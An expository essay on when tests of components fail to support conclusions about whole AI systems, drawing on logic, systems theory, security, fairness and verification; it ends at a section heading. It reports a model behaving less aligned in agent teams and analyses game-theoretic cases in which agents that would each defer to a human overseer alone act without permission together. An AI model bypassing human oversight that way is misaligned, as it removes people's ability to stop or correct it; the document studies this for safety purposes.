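# When analysis of components fails to support conclusions about the whole system

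## What is inferred from parts to whole, and what the inference assumes

Researchers who want to understand or vouch for an AI system usually examine its parts, such as a neuron, a software module, or a single agent (a language model with a role and a task), and then draw a conclusion about the whole. That conclusion can be wrong even when every finding about the parts is right. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, followed Anthropic's published rules of conduct more closely when it worked alone than when copies of it worked as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) confirms this gap for Opus 4.1 but finds smaller gaps in most of the other models it covers.

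Anyone who had tested the model alone and cleared the team on that basis would have reasoned like this:

1. Every component of the system has property P.
2. What is true of the components is true of the system.
3. Therefore the system has property P.

People seldom state line 2. The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, treat it as an unexpressed premise. Lines 1 and 2 together entail line 3, so if the tests on the parts were accurate and the system still lacks P, line 2 is false. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, calls the safety version of line 2 "the compositionality assumption" and argues that it fails for AI agents in general. That is a strong claim, and line 2 is plainly true for some properties of some systems.

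### "Each" and "all together"

Logicians call the mistaken form of this inference the fallacy of composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who concludes that an investigative team is excellent because every member is an excellent researcher. The team may not be excellent if its members cannot work together. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* gives an example closer to engineering, in which someone reasons that a machine should be in perfect working order because every piece of it was new and passed inspection at the factory.

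Inferences from parts to whole can go wrong partly because English often uses the same words for each member of a group and for the group as a whole. A statement about "the agents" may concern each of them separately or all of them together. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, takes a stock example from a logic textbook: a bus uses more gasoline than a car, therefore all buses use more gasoline than all cars. The premise compares one bus with one car, while the conclusion also depends on how many of each there are. The same mistake is easy to make with error rates. Suppose each of 1,000 agents errs in one run out of 1,000, independently of the others. "The agents rarely err" is true of each agent, but if all of them run once, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

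Finocchiaro separates this verbal slip from two other mistakes that go by the same name. One is reasoning from the parts of an object to the whole object, as with the machine. The other is reasoning from the members of a group to the group, as when someone sees that one farmer gains by grazing more cattle on common land and concludes that all the farmers would gain if they all did it. Counting the cattle is not enough to tell whether they would, because each farmer's extra grazing changes what the land yields to the others.

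How often people commit the fallacy is disputed. Richard Whately's 1826 logic textbook called no fallacy more common, whereas Howard Kahane wrote in 1973 that non-trivial real-life examples are unusual. Finocchiaro searched for historical cases and found a few good ones. In one, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that political parties always become oligarchies and that a democratic society must therefore become one too. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a democratic society, unlike a party, lets its parts compete with one another. His objection would hold even if Michels were right about every party, because competition is a relation between parties and can't be found by studying them one by one.

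Finocchiaro adds that an argument from parts to whole can fail as a deduction and still carry some weight as evidence. For example, if a model behaves well on its own, that is a reason to expect a team of its copies to behave well, though how strong a reason is an open question.

### Mass adds up, stability does not

Some properties do pass from parts to whole. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's test requires that the property be absolute and independent of structure. A property is absolute if one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard for its kind. It is independent of structure if rearranging the parts doesn't affect whether the whole has it. Green meets both conditions, and a heap of green peas is green. Light (in weight) is not absolute, because a part and a machine are judged by different standards. Triangular depends on structure, because four triangles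 can form a larger triangle or a rectangle. World-class, said of a football team, meets neither condition.

"Safe", "fair" and "honest" do badly on this test. What counts as safe for a text generator differs from what counts as safe for a system with access to a bank account, and it plainly matters which component passes what to which. A property that fails the test may still carry over from the parts to the whole, but this is not guaranteed. Passing the test does not guarantee it either because, as Finocchiaro points out, the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

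The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt has a more exact account. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, starts from a function that gives the property of the whole in terms of the properties of its parts:

P(S) = F(properties of s<sub>1</sub>, properties of s<sub>2</sub>, …, properties of s<sub>m</sub>)

S is the system, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>m</sub> are its parts, and F states how the parts' properties and connections determine P, a property of the whole. Later sections call F the combination rule. P is a mere aggregate if it meets four conditions.

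1. Intersubstitution: P stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. Size scaling: adding or removing parts changes the amount of P at most, and never its kind.
3. Decomposition and reaggregation: P stays the same when someone splits the system into different groups of parts and puts it back together.
4. Linearity: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing P.

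Mass meets all four conditions, but the stability of a pile of rocks meets hardly any. The pile may collapse if two rocks that aren't exactly alike are swapped, or if one more is added, and it may not stand if it is taken apart and restacked. Weighing every rock would therefore give the weight of the pile but wouldn't show whether it would hold.

Wimsatt's main example is a chain of amplifiers. If three stages multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the chain multiplies it by 30 whatever their order, and adding a stage that multiplies by 4 raises the total to 120. Multiplication seems to breach the linearity condition, but Wimsatt accepts it because the gains add on a logarithmic scale such as decibels. The result depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the stages are connected in series. If some were connected in parallel, the total gain would depend on which stage was where. The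 second is that the stages are perfectly linear, which no real amplifier is, because it runs out of power above some signal level.

For example, suppose a 1-volt signal passes through two stages, one that multiplies its input by 10 and one that halves it, and neither can output more than 6 volts. If the tenfold stage comes first, its output stops at 6 volts instead of reaching 10, and the second stage halves that to 3. If the halving stage comes first, the signal falls to 0.5 volts and then rises to 5. Tests of each stage on a faint signal would have found no fault in either, and their results would have implied an output of 5 volts in both orders.

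Wimsatt thinks such errors are nearly the norm. Investigators find that a property behaves like an aggregate under special conditions, and later forget the conditions. How the system is divided into parts also matters. For example, two whole amplifiers can swap places, but half a resistor does not perform half of a resistor's function.

Studying the parts can still support conclusions about the whole. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor, wired in a closed circuit with a voltage source, make an oscillator, although none of them oscillates alone. Oscillation is not an aggregate property, but circuit theory derives its frequency from measurements of the separate parts and the wiring diagram. The biologist Richard Levins, whose classification Wimsatt builds on, called this kind of system a composed system. Studying the parts in isolation can fully specify them, and their properties and arrangement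 together determine how the system behaves. Levins distinguished composed systems from aggregates, in which arrangement is irrelevant, and from evolved systems, whose parts developed together and may not be clearly separable.

### Nearly decomposable systems

A wide range of systems lies between those whose parts do not interact and those whose parts cannot be separated. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described an important class of them in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions within them.

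Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, it is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After some days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Let r<sub>ij</sub> be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, at most a small number ε for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall or partition.

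In any system with this structure, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's temperature. A subsystem can therefore be studied alone over short periods, but not over long ones. An observer who watched one room for an hour would see no influence from the rooms next door, and would be wrong about its temperature at the end of the week.

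Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable ones, but thought them common in nature and society. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary, finds his account significantly incomplete by the standards of later work on complex adaptive systems. Simon himself had noted a complication in economies, where most industries trade heavily with only a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. A single widely connected part can couple parts that otherwise interact little.

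### Transformers, scaffolds and teams of agents

Most of the evidence on AI concerns three sorts of system, each of which can be a part of the next.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It cuts text into short units and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. The network works through a stack of layers. In each layer attention heads move information from one position to another, and neurons work on one position at a time: a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it reads, passes the sum through a non-linear function and writes out a result. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the vector they read from. This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, and after the last layer the network turns it into probabilities for the next unit of text. Leaving out constant terms, the final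 vector in the usual design is

x<sub>final</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> + h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + … + h<sub>n</sub>

where x<sub>0</sub> represents the input and each h is the output of one head or neuron.

That looks like a perfect aggregate, and the look deceives. The sum is exact, but the terms depend on one another, since a head in layer 20 computes its output from whatever the first 19 layers wrote. The residual stream is in the position of Simon's household consumption, connected to everything. Switch one head off and later heads may change what they write. For this reason researchers measure the interaction of two components, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

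interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

If switching off component A lowers a model's accuracy by 1 point, switching off component B lowers it by 1 point, and switching off both lowers it by 40 points, the interaction is 38 points. Testing one component at a time would miss those 38 points.

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop for taking actions. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request, such as a request to open a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task is done or a limit stops the loop. The model and scaffold together form an agent, whose parts may include a planning step, a memory store and a filter that blocks forbidden actions.

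In a multi-agent system, several agents affect one another. Shen and colleagues built one as a software team, in which a project manager splits a product description into smaller jobs and assigns them as tickets to coding agents. The coding agents work in a shared codebase and communicate only by asking one another for approval. The same model can fill every role, but the parts are still not interchangeable in Wimsatt's sense, because the manager has read the whole description and a coding agent may have seen only one ticket.

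In Levins's terms, a scaffold is mostly a composed system, because programmers wrote its modules separately and know how they connect. A transformer is closer to an evolved system, because training adjusts all of its weights together and does not require an attention head to have a function that makes sense on its own.

### Four assumptions

A conclusion about the whole from findings about the parts rests on four assumptions, which replace the unstated second line of the argument. Later sections test them.

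1. *The investigator examined every relevant part.* Relevant parts can include tools, data and people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which brings the study of industrial accidents to AI, counts humans among the components of a system and often as the most hazardous ones.
2. *The parts behave in the test as they do in use.* The amplifier that ran out of power broke this assumption. An agent can break it too, when a teammate's message puts something in front of it that no test of the agent alone contained.
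3. *The investigator knows the combination rule.* For the oscillator, circuit theory supplies it. For a team of language models that exchange emails there is little so exact.
4. *The property is of a kind that the rule covers.* Multiplying the gains of the stages gives the gain of the chain, and tells nobody how hot the chain will run. A rule that predicts a team's accuracy from the accuracy of its members may be just as useless for predicting whether the team will break the law.

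More and better tests of the parts can support the first two assumptions, but not the third or fourth, which require either a theory of the connections or tests of the parts in combination. The second assumption is also harder to meet than it looks. The philosopher Stuart Glennan held that one should in principle be able to take a part out of a mechanism and study it elsewhere, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) notes that this is perhaps too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Engineers sometimes state this assumption in a contract, which specifies what a component guarantees and the surroundings in which the guarantee holds.

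The reverse inference, from a faulty part to a faulty whole, needs the same assumptions and can fail in the same way. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst observe that sodium and chlorine are poisonous but together make table salt. In a transformer, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote. In a software team, a reviewer can reject a colleague's bad code, although Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap between their teams and the single model. A dangerous-looking neuron or a careless agent is therefore a reason to examine the whole system, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. Arguing from the whole to the parts is a different mistake, the fallacy of division. A cabinet will be irresolute if its resolute ministers want different things, and *Unsafe at any AUC* stresses that a system can have an accident even when every component meets its specification.

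The kinds of evidence in the following sections differ in how much they can show about these assumptions. Theorems can show that checks on single components give no general guarantee. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) does this by proving that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither could reach alone, but the proof does not establish how often real systems fail this way. Other proof methods justify the inference for systems that meet stated conditions, and someone must then check whether a given system meets them. Researchers can measure interaction directly by switching off components inside a network, separately and together, though only for one model and one set of inputs at a time. Rebuilding a model from its explained parts tests the explanations more strictly, because anything they left out shows up as lost performance. Comparisons of modules with complete agents,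 and of single models with teams, come closest to the question a developer faces, but their results are specific to the models, tasks and scoring that the experimenters chose. Simulated populations allow a researcher to vary the connections while holding the members fixed, in a simplified world. Incident records come from systems in real use and can establish that a failure of combination happened. They seldom include cases where the parts combined without trouble, so they are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

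## Theorems in which safe or fair parts form an unsafe or unfair whole

Researchers have disproved the rule that safe parts always form a safe whole by constructing counterexamples for several meanings of "safe", and they have done the same for fairness. The smallest counterexample has three elements.

### Two halves of a forbidden capability

Cosimo Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, gives the three-element case in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Spera describes an AI system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and by rules for which capabilities lead to which others. Each rule has a set of preconditions and a set of results. It applies only when the system has all the preconditions, and the system then gains the results and keeps the capabilities it already had.

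The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that a system starting with A can eventually reach. To compute it, one starts with A, applies every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears.

Spera gives the example of a travel assistant with twelve capabilities. An agent that can only interpret a customer's request gains three more: flight search, hotel search and visa checks. It can gain no others, because finding the best price also requires the customer's profile. An agent that can only retrieve the profile gains nothing. The two agents have five capabilities between them when they work separately, but combining them gives all twelve, including the ability to book the trip.

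The counterexample has the same structure, with a forbidden result at the end.

1. There are three capabilities, u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and f, and f is forbidden.
2. There is one rule: u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> together produce f.
3. Agent A has only u<sub>1</sub>. The rule cannot fire, so cl({u<sub>1</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>} and A is safe.
4. Agent B has only u<sub>2</sub>. Again the rule cannot fire, so cl({u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>2</sub>} and B is safe.
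5. Together they have both preconditions. The rule fires, and cl({u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}.

For example, u<sub>1</sub> could be access to medical records, u<sub>2</sub> the ability to send email outside the company, and f the ability to leak the records.

An ordinary graph cannot show this failure, because each link runs from one capability to one other and means that the first is enough to obtain the second. If a team reaches f, the links lead back from f, one capability at a time, to a capability that one agent had at the start. That agent could have followed the same links alone, so a test of that agent would already have found f. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B) in every such graph. An engineer who draws a system's dependencies as arrows between pairs of tools will therefore miss the problem. Adding a node for "u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>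 together" would let the graph show the failure, as Spera acknowledges, but that node is not a capability of any component.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety from checking only whether each agent alone can reach f. A stricter check of each agent can give that guarantee, because no team can reach f if none of its agents has u<sub>1</sub>. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that a developer who validates components one by one has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully designed they are.

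Checking a whole team is also easy in this model. It requires computing a single closure of the agents' pooled capabilities, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set of capabilities is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems thought to have no fast solution. A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one member is removed. The claim is wrong unless P = NP, since one can decide this by computing the closure of the set and then the closure with each member left out. The hard part in practice is writing down the rules, and nobody has a complete list for a language model with access to the web.

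Spera looked for joint preconditions in 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found at least one in 42.6% of the runs (47.4% of the 500 from ToolBench and 36.5% of the 400 from TaskBench). An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two annotators labelled a tenth of those runs by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but Spera grants that the rule could still systematically count too many or too few. Spera also announces a replication on two more benchmarks but leaves those results blank. More importantly, Spera counted ordinary dependencies, such as a booking that needs both a price and a visa check, and not forbidden results or cases in which separately tested agents each held half of the preconditions.

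Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians know the same effect from rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. Spera claims only the application to AI agents as new. The paper discloses a provisional patent on verifying safety by this closure method, so Spera stands to gain if developers decide that checks on components are not enough. Anyone can check the proof in a minute, but this financial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements.

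### Fair advertisers, unfair advertising

Two systems can also spoil each other's results just by competing. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, work mainly with a standard called individual fairness, under which people who are similar with respect to a task must have similar chances of a good outcome. For a yes-or-no decision this means

|p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>v</sub>| ≤ D(u, v)

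where p<sub>u</sub> and p<sub>v</sub> are the probabilities of a "yes" for persons u and v, and D(u, v) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, D is 0 and their chances must be equal.

Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. One advertiser offers a job and another sells household goods, and each decides independently whether to bid for a given visitor. If both bid, the household advertiser wins because it pays more. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Ana has just had a baby and buys far more household goods, so the household advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2. If D for household goods is 0.6, both advertisers are fair. But a visitor sees the job advertisement only when the job advertiser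 bids and the household advertiser does not:

- Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1
- Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4

Ana has a 0.1 probability of seeing the job ad, and Ben has a 0.4 probability. If the job advertiser tries to compensate by bidding for everyone, Ana's probability rises to 0.2 and Ben's to 0.8, which doubles the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.6.

The website could fix this case by letting the job advertiser win every tie, but Dwork and Ilvento prove that for every tie-breaking rule, there are advertisers who are fair alone but unfair in competition. The theorem covers any two tasks except trivial ones, in which any two people count as either identical or completely different.

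Their remedy is to choose one advertiser at random before anyone bids and let only that one decide. With a fair coin, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the website shows fewer advertisements, and Ana's chance of seeing any at all falls from 0.9 to 0.65.

Fair decisions can add up to an unfair result even without competition. Suppose two colleges each admit applicants with a probability equal to their qualification, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one applicant is rated 0.5 and another 0.01, their chances of admission differ by 0.49 at each college, the most the standard allows. But applicants arguably care most about whether at least one college admits them. Their chances of that are 0.75 and about 0.02, a difference of 0.73. The gap closes if they apply to enough colleges, because both chances approach 1, but few people apply to hundreds.

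Measuring the whole system can also miss the unfairness if the measure is too coarse. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser who notices that too few women see its advertisement and raises its bids for women. The advertisement then reaches more of the women whom the household advertiser doesn't want, but not new mothers, for whom the household advertiser still outbids it. Equal numbers of men and women can end up seeing the job advertisement while new mothers hardly ever see it. The job advertiser may be unable to detect this, because it may not be allowed to record who has children.

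Unfair parts can also form a fair whole. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job. One program shows the job advertisement to Ana with probability 0.8 and to Ben with probability 0.2, and another does the reverse. Each program is very unfair, but a website that flips a coin to decide which one to run shows the advertisement to each person with probability 0.5. Dwork and Ilvento therefore say that testing components without understanding the system is not enough to conclude that the system is fair or that it is unfair.

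### Two secure systems that leak when connected

In the capability and advertising examples, the test of each part left out what the other part would do. Security researchers found decades ago that even analysing each part under every possible input does not always prevent such failures.

McCullough (1987) began this line of work with *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, which concerns computers that handle both secret and public information. A user who sees only the public events should learn nothing about the secret inputs. One version of this requirement, deducibility security, is that whatever the public user observes must be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

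*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example with two machines. Machine A receives secret messages and sends its own at unpredictable times. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly outputs "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it received and sent before the signal. The output reveals nothing about the messages received, because A could always have sent one more of its own. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it. Each machine is secure, whatever its inputs.

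When the two machines are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and A also sends its stop signal to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and no secret message arrives from outside, both count three and output "odd". If one also arrives at A from outside, A counts four and outputs "even" while B still outputs "odd". A public user who sees that the outputs differ knows that someone has sent a secret message.

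Each machine had hidden its secret inputs behind its own unpredictable messages. Once the machines count the same messages, a public user can detect secret inputs by comparing the machines' outputs. This depends on messages passing in both directions. If B's messages no longer reached A, a disagreement between the outputs could come from a message that B had sent, and the public user would learn nothing from it. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves a similar general result for noninterference, a related requirement that secret activity must not affect what public users see. Noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and the paper also gives a way to preserve it when there is.

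A stricter requirement on the parts solves the problem for any pattern of connections. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, calls it restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input may not affect the machine's later public behaviour, so the machine must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. Machine B fails because a secret message just before "stop" changes what B outputs. Brackin and colleagues prove that a system built from restrictive machines is also restrictive, provided each machine can accept any input at any time.

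The weaker requirement fails where many others survive because it concerns secrecy, and whether one run of a system is acceptable then depends on which other runs are possible. Engineers can check many other requirements one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a system must not write to the network after it has read from a file. This is a safety property in the formal sense, a requirement that a specified bad event never happens, and any violation shows in a single finite run.

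Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Someone who sees a 1 cannot tell whether the secret bit is 1. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret bit. Yet each run of this leaky system was also a possible run of the secure one, so nobody could tell from a single run of it that the system had changed.

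Clarkson and Schneider credit John McLean with the first formal account of requirements such as secrecy. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), McLean treats them as properties of whole sets of runs and concludes that an earlier principle from Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport does not apply to them. That principle, a relative of assume-guarantee reasoning, derives what a system satisfies from the specifications of its components, but it covers only properties of single runs.

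On its own, machine A could always have sent one more message without anyone noticing. Once it is connected to machine B, it can do so only if B counts the message as well. The connection therefore rules out some combinations of runs that were possible when the machines were separate. Removing runs can't make a system violate a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file", but it can violate secrecy, which depends on alternative runs being possible. Individual fairness is also a requirement on many possible runs. A single auction in which Ana misses the job advertisement doesn't violate it, because unfairness can be seen only by comparing Ana's chances with Ben's.

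McLean also sorts security requirements by whether they still hold when systems are connected in different ways. A version of noninterference for unpredictable systems still holds when one system feeds another, but is not guaranteed to when there is feedback. A stronger requirement, separability, holds in both cases.

### Agents that would each wait for permission

A recent theorem concerns corrigibility, the willingness of an AI agent to let people oversee it and switch it off. The theorem builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which describes why an agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to be corrigible. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Acting has a value u, which is the same for the agent and the person and may be negative, and switching off has value 0. If the person knows u and always decides correctly,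 an agent that waits gets u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so it never does worse than by acting at once. But people make mistakes, which gives an agent that is confident about u a reason not to wait.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate where the balance lies. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is best when

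|μ| ≤ σ<sup>2</sup> / (2β)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a value of 0.4 waits for permission, and one that expects 0.6 goes ahead without it.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent, which *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) had already done, but only in simpler special cases. Their two agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Both answer to the same person and receive the same payoff, but they may hold different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is best for it when the other agent is off. For the pair to be corrigible, both waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. There must also be no equilibrium in which an agent does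 strictly better by not waiting.

In the example, each agent controls one of a firm's two advertising campaigns. If both campaigns run, the firm divides its budget between them and the joint value is 0.4u<sub>1</sub> + 0.6u<sub>2</sub>. Each agent expects a value of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. The table gives the payoffs the agents expect, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
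|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The same is true of agent 2 when agent 1 is off. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting, and agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Once both are acting, neither gains by switching back to waiting. This is the only equilibrium in fixed choices, although both agents would expect more if both waited. Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

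Corrigibility does carry over in one case. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the joint value is simply u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>, with no interaction between the two actions, the pair is corrigible exactly when each agent is. They call this case "knife-edge" because any interaction at all can break it. Suppose the joint value is u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + c. If the other agent acts, an agent has to decide as if its own action were worth c more. With c = 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 decides as if it expected 0.55, which is over the limit, so it stops waiting. An agent that expected 0.2 would still wait. A small interaction therefore destroys the general guarantee but changes the behaviour only of agents that were already near the limit, such as those in the advertising example, at 0.48.

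The definition of group corrigibility is also demanding. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the pair counts as incorrigible because the second exists. The payoffs don't make the second equilibrium more likely than the first, and the systems might avoid it if the model allowed them to communicate.

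### From a counterexample to a failure rate

A counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it is not evidence of how many real teams fail, because whoever constructs it chooses parts and connections that make the whole fail.

Estimating a failure rate for Spera's model would require knowing how many forbidden results have joint preconditions and how often developers split those preconditions between agents. The rate would also depend on team size, because a combination that is rare among pairs of agents may be fairly common among large teams. If one pair in 1,000 holds the two halves of a forbidden capability, a team of two contains 0.001 such pairs on average, while a team of 20, which has 190 pairs, contains 0.19.

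Advertising provides some evidence from working systems. Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of advertisements for careers in science and technology. The advertisements were meant to be gender-neutral, but high demand for the attention of some groups made their delivery uneven. Dwork and Ilvento believe this happens often in practice. The study supports the mechanism they describe, but determining how often it occurs would take measurements across many advertisers and platforms.

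## Proof methods that let checks on parts cover the whole

Checks on components can cover the whole system if each check states what the component needs from its surroundings and someone proves that the surroundings provide it. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract that pairs an assumption about its surroundings with a guarantee that depends on that assumption.

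### The rule for two components

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest rule. It concerns two components, M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, a property P that the whole system should have, and an assumption A.

1. M<sub>1</sub> ensures P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
2. M<sub>2</sub> satisfies A in any surroundings.
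3. Therefore M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together ensure P.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds only within a limit it receives from a policy service. Suppose the company wants no single refund to exceed $100. The agent is M<sub>1</sub>, the policy service is M<sub>2</sub>, and A is the assumption that no limit reaching the agent exceeds $100. For step 1, a programmer shows that the refund tool rejects any amount above the limit it received. For step 2, another programmer shows that the service sets every limit to the smaller of the order price and $100. Neither programmer has to examine the other's component. If the company replaces the policy service, only step 2 needs a new proof.

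The proof establishes only P, which limits single refunds, so the agent could pay one customer $100 fifty times without violating either contract. The proof also depends on how the components are connected. If someone later lets the agent read limits from customers' emails, the policy service no longer ensures A, and step 1 no longer proves anything about the refunds.

### When each component relies on the other

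In many systems, neither component can guarantee anything unconditionally. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two small programs. Program C repeatedly copies the value of d into c, and program D repeatedly copies the value of c into d. Both values start at 0. C guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and D guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0.

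The conclusion that both values stay at 0 is valid, even though the reasoning seems circular. If either value ever changed, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both values would have been 0 until then, so the program that made the change would have violated its guarantee while its assumption still held. Neither program can do that, so neither value ever changes.

The argument fails if "is always 0" becomes "eventually equals 1". C guarantees that c eventually equals 1 if d eventually does, and D guarantees that d eventually equals 1 if c eventually does, yet both values stay at 0 forever. There is no first moment at which a program fails to do something eventually, because it could always do it later.

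The same thing can happen to a pair of AI agents. Suppose a coding agent merges a change only after a reviewer approves it, and the reviewer approves only changes that are already merged. The pair will never merge an unapproved change, because it will never merge any change.

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy developed an early form of the circular rule for processes that communicate only by messages. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (1982), which they wrote with a third author, describes the method. It proves safety properties by induction on the number of messages, showing that if all messages so far were acceptable, the next one will be too. For liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, it uses arguments like those for program termination, which typically find a quantity that falls at every step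 and cannot fall forever.

Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993) proves a much more general rule. Its main condition is that assumptions be safety properties, while guarantees may include liveness. In a later paper, they also require each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Otherwise c and d could both jump to 1 in the same step without violating either contract.

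These rules have limits that matter for AI. Abadi and Lamport point out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a proof that a team never leaks data doesn't show that the team ever finishes a task. Their rule also covers only properties of single runs, so it doesn't apply to an AI model's error rate, secrecy or individual fairness. For example, a contract can limit the average response time within a run, but not the average over all possible runs.

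Failure to find a proof is weak evidence that a system is faulty. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several valid proof rules cannot prove certain true statements about two-component systems, most of them liveness properties.

### Adding up privacy losses

Privacy is one area in which researchers designed a property so that it would combine well. Cynthia Dwork, whose work on fairness appears above, introduced differential privacy with three colleagues in 2006. A procedure that publishes statistics has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set of possible outputs,

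Pr(output in the set, from database 1) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(output in the set, from database 2)

If ε is 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.105. Over ten such releases, the factors multiply to at most e<sup>1.0</sup>, or about 2.72, so the total privacy loss is at most 1.0. This bound holds even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and regardless of what else the analyst knows about the people in the database.

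The rule requires each release to use fresh random noise. Suppose a hospital publishes its number of patients plus a random number, and later publishes the number of patients minus the same random number. Each release can meet the limit alone, but their average is the exact count. Similarly, McCullough's two machines leaked because, once connected, they no longer had separate sources of unpredictability. Someone must also count every release, because an unrecorded eleventh would raise the limit to 1.1.

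### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

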